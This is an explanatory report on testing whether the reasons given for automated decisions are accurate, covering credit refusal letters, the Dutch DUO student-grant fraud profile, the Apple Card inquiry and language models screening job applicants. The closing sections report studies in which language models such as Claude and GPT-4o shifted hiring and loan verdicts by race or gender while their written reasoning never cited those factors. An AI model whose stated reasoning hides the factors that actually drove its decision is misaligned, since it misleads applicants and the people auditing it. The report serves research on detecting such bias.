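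If the reference is close to the pass mark, resetting a single factor may also fail to reverse a refusal, even when that factor cost the applicant points. If the reference scored exactly 600, the car-loan applicant's contributions would have to add up to 35 points. On a scorecard, if both variables had cost him points, each would account for fewer than 35, so resetting either one alone could not reverse the refusal. A lender that chooses this reference, for the good reasons given above, should therefore record how many points each reset recovers and also reset all the stated factors together.

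### Correlated variables and impossible records

Many credit variables carry much the same information. Debt-to-income ratio, for example, is partly calculated from income. If a model can predict default almost as well from either, small chance differences in training may determine which one it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives an example in which a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. An explanation method can rank income as the most important variable in about half of the models and debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

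They proved that no ranking can avoid the problem entirely. If two variables are interchangeable, equally good models exist that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that accurately describes each model must therefore change when the model does. To keep the ranking stable, the software would have to either report a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete, or misdescribe some of the models.

A letter can be accurate despite such a change, because the retrained model may really depend on the debt ratio where the old one depended on income, and the letter must describe the model that refused the applicant. But the accuracy of the old model's letters is only weak evidence that the new one's are accurate. Caraker and colleagues can bring the rate of reversals below 1% by averaging the explanations of at least 25 models. A lender that did this but used only one of the models to make decisions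 would risk giving a reason that did not apply to that model. It could avoid this mismatch by also basing its decisions on the models' average score.

Resetting one of several related variables can also create a record that no applicant could have. Card use is the balance divided by the limit. If a tester resets card use from 90% to 30% but leaves a balance of $9,000 and a limit of $10,000, the three figures contradict one another. The model will still return a score, but it has never been trained on such a case, so the score may not reflect how it treats real people. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three figures together. But if the decision then reverses, the tester cannot tell whether the letter should cite heavy card use, a large balance or a low limit.

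They did not check whether the mixed records combined values from different groups plausibly. A mixed record could show a late payment from four years ago on a credit file that is two years old. This did little visible harm in their simulation, where the model's typical error was 0.24–0.27 log odds on mixed records and 0.23–0.30 on refused applicants. But that comparison covers six groups of variables, and a model with a thousand inputs allows far more impossible combinations.

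### How often methods disagree

Recent research has measured disagreement in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudjianto and Burakov | The people used as references | Different top reason for 32% of simulated refusals |
| Caraker and colleagues | The trained model | Unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets |
| *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) | The explanation method, on German credit data | LIME shared only 6 top variables with the SHAP methods |
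| *CredWise* (2026) | The year of the loans, 2017 or 2018 | Almost identical rankings (correlation 0.9959) |

SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, and LIME, described earlier, fits a simpler model around one case. In the German data, the SHAP methods agreed on the ten most important variables, but two of the methods gave the same rank to only seven of the ten. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that in a model of credit-card default, the consistency of a variable's SHAP values across model runs depended on how important the variable was.

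Apart from the 32%, these results mostly concern how important variables are across many applicants. A refusal letter concerns one person, so the figures are not rates of wrong letters. *CredWise* found that rankings stayed stable over two years even though the input data changed, most of all in card use. This does not contradict the results on retraining, because it does not show that rankings would stay stable if a new model were trained.

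Tests of explanations can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement* considers three common ones. The first compares the contributions with how the score changes when the inputs change. The second keeps only the stated factors, and the third removes them. The paper shows that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender should therefore choose its test before it sees which tests its reasons pass.

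### Replaying logged refusals

A lender can check its letters by rerunning past decisions, provided it has kept the inputs, the model version and the reasons it sent. A routine check could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of refusals for each reason code, using the wording in the letters that went out.
2. Rerun each case with the inputs and the model version used at the time, and confirm that the score and the refusal are the same.
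3. Reset the stated factor to the reference value, along with any figures that depend on it, and record the new score and decision.
4. Do the same for each factor that the letter did not state.
5. Reset all the stated factors together.
6. Repeat the check after every change to the model, the reference or the table of phrases.

The second step, the rerun, tests the records. If it produces a different score, the lender has probably lost an input or saved the wrong model version, and the later steps would not show why it refused that applicant. The rerun must also include any automatic rules. If a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, CFPB commentary requires it to name the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever score the model would have given.

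If resetting the stated factor reverses only 40% of refusals, that could be a poor result, or it could mean that most of the applicants were so far below the cut-off that no single change would have helped. The fourth step helps to tell these apart by resetting other factors for the same people. The results below are invented and cover 200 refusals for each reason code.

| Reason in the letter | Reversed by resetting the stated factor | Reversed by resetting the most effective unstated factor |
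|---|---|---|
| High card use | 148 (74%) | 22 (11%) |
| Short credit history | 116 (58%) | 104 (52%), number of open accounts |
| Too many recent credit enquiries | 14 (7%) | 122 (61%), loan amount relative to the car's value |

The letters citing card use look sound. Those citing short history are probably true but incomplete, because they left out the number of open accounts, which made nearly as much difference. The two variables may overlap, so the lender should reset them together. The letters citing enquiries are probably wrong. One possible cause is a model update that changed the order of the variables but not the table of phrases, so that the software attached the phrase for enquiries to a different variable. Someone should compare the table with the model's inputs, as Earnest could have done with its menu.

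When the lender compares a thousand unstated factors, one may look influential by chance. To check, the lender can find the factor with the largest effect in half the sample and measure its effect in the other half. It should also read some individual cases, because the average can be high even if the stated reason is always false for one group of applicants.

The check cannot show which reference applicants should be compared with. A lender that resets variables to the average approved applicant's values tests whether its reasons hold relative to those values. Repeating the replay with each of the two references that the CFPB commentary accepts would show how many of the reasons depend on the choice of reference.

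Neither an applicant nor an outside researcher without access to the model can run these checks. Examiners can run them themselves or ask for the lender's results. Examiners should choose the sample, for the same reason that the expert in CK's case wanted the court to choose the scores.

### US federal rules since 2025

On 12 May 2025, four months after publishing its findings on car loans, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents. These included Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular on sample forms. In its January findings, the CFPB had relied on the 2022 circular to say that lenders may use after-the-fact methods to find reasons, but must be able to validate that those methods are accurate.

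CFPB commentary requires lenders to give accurate reasons in refusal letters, but it does not explicitly require them to validate the software that produces those reasons. A lender that never tests its software cannot know whether its reasons are accurate. The commentary does explicitly require lenders that use an applicant's age in a scoring system to revalidate the system often enough to show that it still predicts risk.

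The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for it. A lender can still break the law by designing or applying apparently neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

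Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit. The rule does not amend § 1002.9, which covers refusal letters, or its commentary. It amends the sections on discouraging applicants, using information, special credit programmes and lenders' tests of their own practices (§§ 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15), along with some of the commentary. Under a revised comment on special credit programmes, lenders must notify the people they refuse "as required by § 1002.9". In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, also lists refusal letters among the parts left unchanged.

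In the January 2025 findings, examiners told the car-loan companies to validate their reasons and to look for models with less discriminatory effects. The CFPB no longer accepts the legal theory behind much of the second instruction, but the instruction to validate reasons still has its basis in § 1002.9 of the regulation.

Some states' laws can still treat unequal effects as discrimination. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with such effects may be unlawful there, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The law firm also notes that applicants can sue lenders under the federal Act. But an applicant would have to suspect that a reason was false before suing over it.

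## Dutch student grants and the Apple Card: comparing outcomes across groups

Comparing outcomes across groups requires only records of the decisions and of each person's group, whereas rerunning a refused application requires the lender's model. The comparison tests a claim that organisations often make or imply, that they base their decisions only on certain factors. Auditors in the Netherlands used this method to examine how a government agency chose students for fraud checks, and New York's financial regulator used it to investigate complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women.

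### Unequal rates and accurate explanations

Suppose an agency states that it selects students for checks by their type of education alone. Two students on the same type of course should then have the same chance of selection, whatever group they belong to:

P(selected | factors, group) = P(selected | factors)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance of selection for members of one group who share certain values of the stated factors, and the right side is the chance for everyone who shares those values. The two are equal if the decision depends only on the stated factors and on luck unrelated to group, such as a lottery among students with the same score, because the lottery gives those students the same chance whatever their group.

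The groups can still have different overall rates. Each group's overall rate is an average of the rates for each value of the factors, weighted by how common that value is in the group:

P(selected | group) = Σ P(selected | factors) × P(factors | group)

Suppose the agency selects 20% of vocational students and 5% of other students for a check, and these rates are the same in groups A and B. Group A is 60% vocational and group B is 20%. Group A's overall rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, and group B's is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. Students in group A are 1.75 times as likely to be checked, yet the agency's explanation is accurate. The table compares this case with two in which the explanation is inaccurate.

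| | Vocational students selected, group A | Vocational students selected, group B | Others selected, both groups | Overall, group A | Overall, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation accurate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Group A treated more harshly | 25% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |
| Group A treated more leniently | 10% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

In the second row, the overall gap is nine percentage points. Six come from the mix of courses. The other three arise because the agency selects group A's vocational students more often than group B's, which type of education cannot explain. The agency may be using group membership, or something correlated with it, such as region.

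The tester's data could also be too coarse. Suppose the agency selects 30% of students on basic vocational courses and 15% of those on advanced ones, but the tester's data labels both "vocational". If two thirds of group A's vocational students take basic courses and one third of group B's do, the tester will find selection rates of 25% for group A and 20% for group B, even though the agency treats everyone on the same type of course alike.

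In the third row, both groups have an overall rate of 8%, so comparing overall rates would show no difference. Only a comparison within vocational education reveals that the agency selects group A's students half as often as the other group's. Even that comparison would miss an unstated factor unrelated to group. For example, if the agency also favoured checking people born on a Tuesday, this would affect both groups equally.

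### How DUO chose whom to visit

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some claim it without living at the address they give, so DUO sends inspectors to visit a small share of them. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help choose which students to visit. The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit examined the process at DUO's request, and Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), or "Preventing bias", gives the formula:

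risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the lowest vocational level to 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were young or had registered close to their parents' address. An adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on how old they were when they left home and when they moved to their current address. A 23-year-old registered three kilometres from her parents got 55 points. With no adjustment, multiplying by the education factor would give her a score of 66 at the lowest vocational level and 44 at university. DUO treated 60 or more as high risk, so she would be high risk only on the vocational course.

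A member of staff then went through each region's list, usually from the highest score down, and chose students to check. Written instructions allowed exceptions to that order. Staff were to leave out student houses, couples and single parents, and to look for students registered near their parents, at crowded addresses or with elderly people they were not related to. The list also showed students' names.

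The profile's three criteria (education, age and distance) had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. They describe the risk profile well, apart from the adjustment. But they only partly explain how DUO chose whom to visit, because they leave out what the staff did.

### From lawyers' files to national statistics

In 2023, journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency asked lawyers about students they had represented in disputes with DUO over the grant. Of the 376 students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. This is weak evidence about how DUO selected students, because it covers only those who contested an accusation with a lawyer's help and does not show how many students of any background DUO visited. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, nevertheless suspended the algorithm and ordered that checks rely on random samples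 for the time being, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

DUO had no data on students' origins, so it could not compare outcomes across groups itself. This is a common obstacle because European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. In *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, its investigation for the ministry, the consultancy PwC used migration statistics for each postcode area instead. It could conclude only that it was not fully certain that DUO had treated like cases alike.

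Algorithm Audit considered the same approach and rejected it because postcode statistics describe all residents, and students live where they do for different reasons than other people. If 40% of a district's residents have a migration background, the share among its students could be far lower or higher.

Algorithm Audit had no data on students' origin, but it could still compare home visits with risk scores. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit suggested that staff instructions were the likely cause of this gap, since staff were told to look for short distances from the parents' address, which were already included in the score. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because staff started with the highest scores. The chance of a visit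 would be expected to rise faster than the score even if staff had followed the ranking by score exactly.

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands gave the auditors the missing figures by linking DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It shared only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never saw any individual's origin. Earlier figures had relied on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

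### Comparing students in the same risk category

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22% of the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014 had a non-European background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The profile placed these students in the high-risk group 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, or roughly 3.2% of them compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

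The doubling at the first stage is like the first row of the invented table. The profile did not use origin, but two of its criteria were closely associated with it. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those on the lowest vocational level and 13.2% of those at university. They also made up 42.1% of those registered within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% of those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these two criteria, because these students tended to be older and the profile gave younger students more points. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, describes the same mechanism in a fraud model that uses postcodes, because people of different ethnic backgrounds are not spread evenly across the Netherlands.

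If the profile explained the whole gap, it should disappear among students in the same risk category. It did not.

| Risk category, 2014 | Students | Selected for a check | Non-European share of those selected | Non-European share of the rest | Chance of selection relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | 42,800 | 2,400 | 73.9% | 33.7% | 5.5 times |
| Average or lower | 171,810 | 640 | 25.0% | 15.3% | 1.8 times |
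| Unknown | 34,050 | 140 | 60.0% | 38.2% | 2.3 times |

The same figures show that the risk categories account for only part of the gap. If everyone in a category had been equally likely to be selected, students with a non-European background would have made up about 32% of those selected. Their actual share was 63%. The categories therefore explain the rise from 22% to 32%, but not the further rise to 63%.

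(The selected students in the table add up to 3,180, but elsewhere the addendum gives 2,810. The smaller total equals the number of visits with a recorded result, so it probably excludes visits that could not take place. The non-European share is about the same either way.)

The broad categories raise the measurement problem described earlier. The high-risk group included scores from 60 to 180, and students with a non-European background may have been nearer the top. But they made up only 43.5% of the very-high category, so even if staff had selected students only from that category, at random, the share would have been well below 63%. Differences in score are therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

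The staff instructions could explain much of the bias in manual selection. Students of Dutch origin may have been more likely to live in student houses, which DUO did not visit, while those from other backgrounds may have been more likely to live with relatives or in crowded homes. Region may also have played a role, because the number of visits depended on contracts with local inspection firms. If firms in the large cities had more capacity, students there would have had a greater chance of a visit than students elsewhere with the same score. Names may also have influenced staff. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but its research did not cover how the bias arose.

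The results of the visits could be used to defend the staff, but they would not make the three published criteria a complete explanation. According to the addendum, about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of unlawful use, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit warns against concluding that students with a non-European background broke the rules more often, because the people visited were not a random sample and nobody could examine whether the visits themselves were biased. Even if the results were sound, they would mean that staff had used informative clues beyond the risk score that the published criteria did not include.

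### A ratio of 0.9 and some very small groups

The 2019 data show that similar overall rates can hide disparities. That year the profile put students with a non-European background in the high-risk group 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. But it could not score anyone whose parents' address was unknown, so it put them in an "unknown" category. They included many students who had migrated from outside Europe, some of them as refugees. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the two highest categories, and DUO selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often overall.

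Splitting the data to find such patterns produces small groups. Among students whom the profile rated average or lower in 2019, those with a non-European background were 4.2 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin, but only about 60 students with these ratings were selected. The published percentages would fit 30 selected students with a non-European background and 20 of Dutch origin. If those were the counts, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 6, because the counts were rounded to the nearest ten.

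There is even less data on whether some groups misused the grant more often. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found unlawful use in 3.6% (about 14 students) and 3.8% (about 11 students). If the 2014 sample had the same mix as all grant holders, it contained about 85 students with a non-European background. If three of them had misused the grant, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

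### Searching for bias without group data

Algorithm Audit later tested a method for agencies that cannot obtain the statistics on origin that Statistics Netherlands provided. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used software that repeatedly splits people into clusters to find clusters in which an outcome, here a high-risk rating, is unusually common. The software uses no information about origin. It found three clusters in the 2014 data. The profile had rated 50% of students high risk in the worst-affected cluster, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate that about 41% of students in the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

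The method would have given DUO a good reason to ask who these students were, but it could not have tested whether the published criteria were the whole explanation. The researchers formed the clusters from education, age and distance, the same three factors that determined the score, so the clusters' scores would be expected to differ. Showing that DUO selected students of different origins at different rates *within* a risk category requires data on origin.

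### Ten years without a comparison

Dijkgraaf apologised on 1 March 2024, before the data on origin were available. In his letter, published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), he accepted that certain groups of students had been disproportionately likely to get a home visit. The later figures suggested a stronger distortion than PwC's work had, according to *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer*, a ministry memo. Holstege and colleagues report that the government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

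In *Vragen van het lid Soepboer*, the MP Soepboer (2024) cited the minister's statement that, according to PwC, data on origin had played no direct role in selection. Algorithm Audit also found that the profile did not use origin directly. Even if the statement is true, it can leave students with a poor understanding of how DUO selected them.

In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO asked the same narrow question, whether the profile discriminated directly, and concluded that it did not. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had looked into indirect discrimination then, or had ever measured how the profile affected different groups. DUO did report yearly on effectiveness, and by that measure the process worked. In 2014, checks found unlawful use in 38.9% of selected cases, about eleven times the rate in the random sample.

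Algorithm Audit also found no evidence that parliament, journalists, lawyers or anyone else had pointed out the risk of bias in the published criteria. But people had complained about the checks themselves. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers and a student had told DUO of their suspicions, although DUO had claimed it never received such a warning. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister told an MP he regretted that the bias had gone unnoticed for ten years, and said the follow-up included better evaluation and handling of warnings. A state commission on discrimination and racism has since gone further and advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

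### Complaints about the Apple Card

In August 2019, Apple launched the Apple Card, a credit card, with Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. In November, a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. He suspected sex discrimination, and customer service staff could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, as PaymentsJournal reports. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

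These comparisons don't control for credit history. Each couple shared their money, but the bank assessed each applicant's own credit record, and spouses can have very different ones. If only the husband's name is on the mortgage, only he builds up a history of repaying it. Complaints on Twitter are also a poor sample, because a couple in which the wife got the higher limit would have had little reason to join in.

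New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a much broader test. The regulator obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It analysed them with regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

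outcome = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × income + … + c × woman

The last term equals *c* for women and zero for men, so *c* estimates the gap between men and women who are alike in the other factors. If the bank judged applicants only by those factors, *c* should be close to zero. Regression is useful here because few applicants may match exactly on score, income, debts and missed payments.

The regulator concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of disparate impact, a standard that federal credit rules have since dropped. In something like a record check, it also asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained to the regulator. The bank identified the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debt or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow the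 bank's own policy.

The dataset is large enough that chance is unlikely to have concealed a large gap. If half the applicants were women, the margin of error on a simple difference in approval rates would be about 0.3 percentage points. The finding is otherwise hard to assess from outside, because the report does not include an estimate of *c*, a list of the factors in the regression, or unadjusted approval rates or credit limits for men and women.

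It also doesn't describe how the regulator knew each applicant's sex, which lenders are not allowed to consider. Errors in that information would make a gap look smaller. For example, if an analyst inferred sex from first names for equal numbers of men and women, and got 5% of each group wrong, the measured gap would be 90% of the real one.

### The bank could explain its decisions, but not to customers

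The regulator was more critical of how the bank treated customers. Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions about the complainants when the regulator asked, but it had left them confused. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit. Customers unhappy with their terms had to wait six months to appeal. The regulator thought the bank had rushed to meet a launch date and was unprepared for its model to produce results that surprised people.

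After the complaints, the bank dropped the six-month wait. Apple's website now lists the kinds of data behind a decision, and in June 2020 the two companies introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to get a card. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved. The entrepreneur's wife still could not have learned from this general advice why her limit was so low.

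So the evidence that the bank treated men and women alike did not show that its explanations were adequate. It also could not have shown that they were true, because a lender can give men and women the same false reason equally often.

### Which factors to adjust for

Adjusting a group comparison for a factor removes the part of the gap associated with that factor, so the choice of factors can decide the result. If an organisation claims to use only certain factors, the tester should adjust for all of them and no others. Adjusting for an unstated factor could hide its influence, which the test is meant to detect. At DUO, for example, adjusting for whether a student lived with relatives might have reduced the gap, even though that factor was missing from the published criteria.

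Whether the treatment was fair is a separate question, because the stated factors may themselves be unjustified. Algorithm Audit points out that the 5.5-fold gap within the high-risk group comes on top of risk scores that were already biased. The random samples gave no consistent support for using type of education to predict misuse. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government accepted that type of education had therefore not been a justified criterion, but noted that Dutch equal treatment law does not cover it. Amnesty International goes further in *Profiled without protection*, arguing that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. Someone who accepts either argument would not want to adjust for education when measuring the harm, even though DUO had disclosed it as a factor.

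Credit history raises the same problem. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledges that credit scores can reflect past discrimination by race and sex, even when a lender complies with the law. Adjusting for credit scores tests whether the bank treated women differently from men with similar records, but not whether women had worse records because of earlier unequal treatment.

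A factor that an analyst adjusts for can itself be a result of the treatment under investigation. Suppose a lender gives a man a credit limit of $5,000 and an otherwise identical woman a limit of $2,000, and each spends $1,000 a month. A year later, the lender refuses to raise her limit because she uses 50% of it, while he uses 20% of his. An analyst who compares men and women using the same share of their limits will find that the lender treats them alike, even though the lender's earlier discrimination caused the woman's higher share.

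Researchers also disagree about which outcomes to compare. Holstege and colleagues compared the proportions rated high risk, partly because DUO had established for only 3,179 of the students whether the grant was lawful. Others would compare how often checks found nothing. By that measure, Algorithm Audit found that students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that revealed no unlawful use. Rathenau Instituut's *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) explains that an algorithm can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another, and argues that choosing between them is a political decision.

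An auditor can make the dispute easier to follow by publishing the unadjusted gap and then showing how it changes as each factor is added. Algorithm Audit published results for each stage and risk category, so readers who object to one of DUO's criteria can see roughly how much of the gap depends on it. The Apple Card report gives only the adjusted conclusion, so a reader who thinks credit history should not count cannot tell whether women's limits were lower before the adjustment, or by how much.

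## Language models screening applicants: factors the stated reasoning leaves out

An employer can give a language model a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model returns a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. The employer may paste the reasons into a rejection email or keep them in case the applicant asks, and they then become its stated explanation. An examiner could check the reasons given by the car lenders' software because it calculated them from a credit score. A language model writes both the verdict and the reasons, and leaves no such calculation to check.

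Checking the stated reasons against the résumé rarely reveals an omitted factor, because the reasons usually describe the résumé correctly. An applicant who is told she lacks experience with cloud software can confirm that her résumé doesn't mention any, but she still can't tell whether the model would have overlooked this under a different name. To find out, someone has to submit the same résumé under both names and compare the verdicts and the reasons.

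### One résumé, two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave 111 résumés of IT workers names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked several models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. One of these forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as firmly as it forbade penalising them.

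With a bare prompt, the instructions worked and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more like a real employer's, adding the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer yes or no, Meta's text produced gaps of 6–9 percentage points in interview rates. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.)

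The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, though they might have explained the direction of the gaps.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In the conditions with significant gaps, they found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, using a prompt under which it interviewed Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's identity, but its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender as a factor in any of these cases.

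In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It showed about 20 years in IT, an engineering degree and a military career. For both candidates, Claude wrote that the experience was mostly in government and that the résumé could be more polished. It described Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker on the grounds that the same weaknesses "might not put him in the top tier", an explanation that would seem reasonable to a recruiter who read only his rejection.

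A single pair proves little, because the verdict might have changed by chance, and this pair differs in both race and sex. The evidence that identity mattered is the gap across all the résumés.

Removing names would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also tested models on anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college's alumni network. Four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

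The researchers used the same open models to test the cause more directly. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed texts about Black and White people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represented race. They did the same for gender. While a model assessed a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along each direction. With this change, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, which is good evidence that the open models' representations of race and gender affected their verdicts. They could not do the same to Claude, so for the 63 résumés they had only its answers and its reasoning.

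### A search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look at race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. They look for *unverbalised biases*, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that it does not cite in its written reasoning. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. Their procedure works as follows:

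1. **Propose factors.** Software sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests features that might sway a biased assessor. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. **Create pairs.** Another model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model checks a sample of up to 100 pairs, and the software drops the factor unless at least three quarters of them change nothing else that matters.
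3. **Drop openly cited factors.** The model under test assesses a sample of the original applications. If it gives the factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the software drops that factor.
4. **Find the flipped pairs.** The model assesses both versions of each application, and the software picks out the pairs with different verdicts.
5. **Read the reasoning.** A language model acting as judge checks whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs cites the factor. Above 30%, the software drops it.
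6. **Test the direction.** A statistical test shows whether significantly more pairs flipped one way than the other, with a correction for the number of factors.
7. **Continue or stop.** The software starts with about 200 pairs per factor and adds more in stages until the result is clear or the applications run out.

In the formal definition, x⁺ is the version of application x with the factor and x⁻ the version without it. M is the model's decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The flipped pairs form two sets:

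D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1}

V(x) is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the factor and 0 if neither does. The factor is an unverbalised bias if the sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly and

[ Σ V(x) ] ÷ [ number of flipped pairs ] ≤ τ

where the sum runs over the flipped pairs and τ is the citation threshold, which Arcuschin and colleagues set at 0.3.

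### McNemar's test

The test for direction is McNemar's test, which uses only the flipped pairs. Suppose a tester makes 1,336 pairs of résumés, where only one résumé in each pair mentions voluntary work, and the model decides as follows.

| | Accepted without voluntary work | Rejected without voluntary work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with voluntary work | 600 | 60 |
| Rejected with voluntary work | 30 | 646 |

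The 1,246 pairs with matching verdicts carry no information about direction. If voluntary work made no difference, each of the 90 flipped pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 45 of each. The test statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0016. The size of the effect is the difference between the counts divided by all the pairs, 30 ÷ 1,336, or about 2.2 percentage points. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more cautious. The statistic is then 9.3 and the probability 0.0022.)

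Whether a probability of 0.0016 is convincing depends on how many factors the tester tried. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 40 irrelevant factors should produce about two false alarms. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Voluntary work passes if the tester tried 20 factors, which makes the threshold 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, but fails if they tried 40, which lowers it to 0.00125. In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues had 71 factors left to test on Claude Sonnet 4 after dropping those it openly cited, so a factor needed a probability below about 0.0007.

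Checking the results repeatedly as data arrive creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore demand much stronger evidence early on. The threshold after a fraction *t* of the applications is

2 × [ 1 − Φ( z ÷ √t ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives the corrected threshold when *t* = 1. For 20 factors, the threshold is 0.0025 at the end but only about 0.00002 at the halfway point. The software also abandons a factor if its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

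### Seven models and three tasks

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model screened 1,336 résumés and assessed up to 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The effects below are in percentage points, and the ranges include different ways of signalling the same factor.

| Task | Uncited factor that raised acceptance | Models affected | Effect |
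|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name or pronouns | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black identity, usually signalled by name | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
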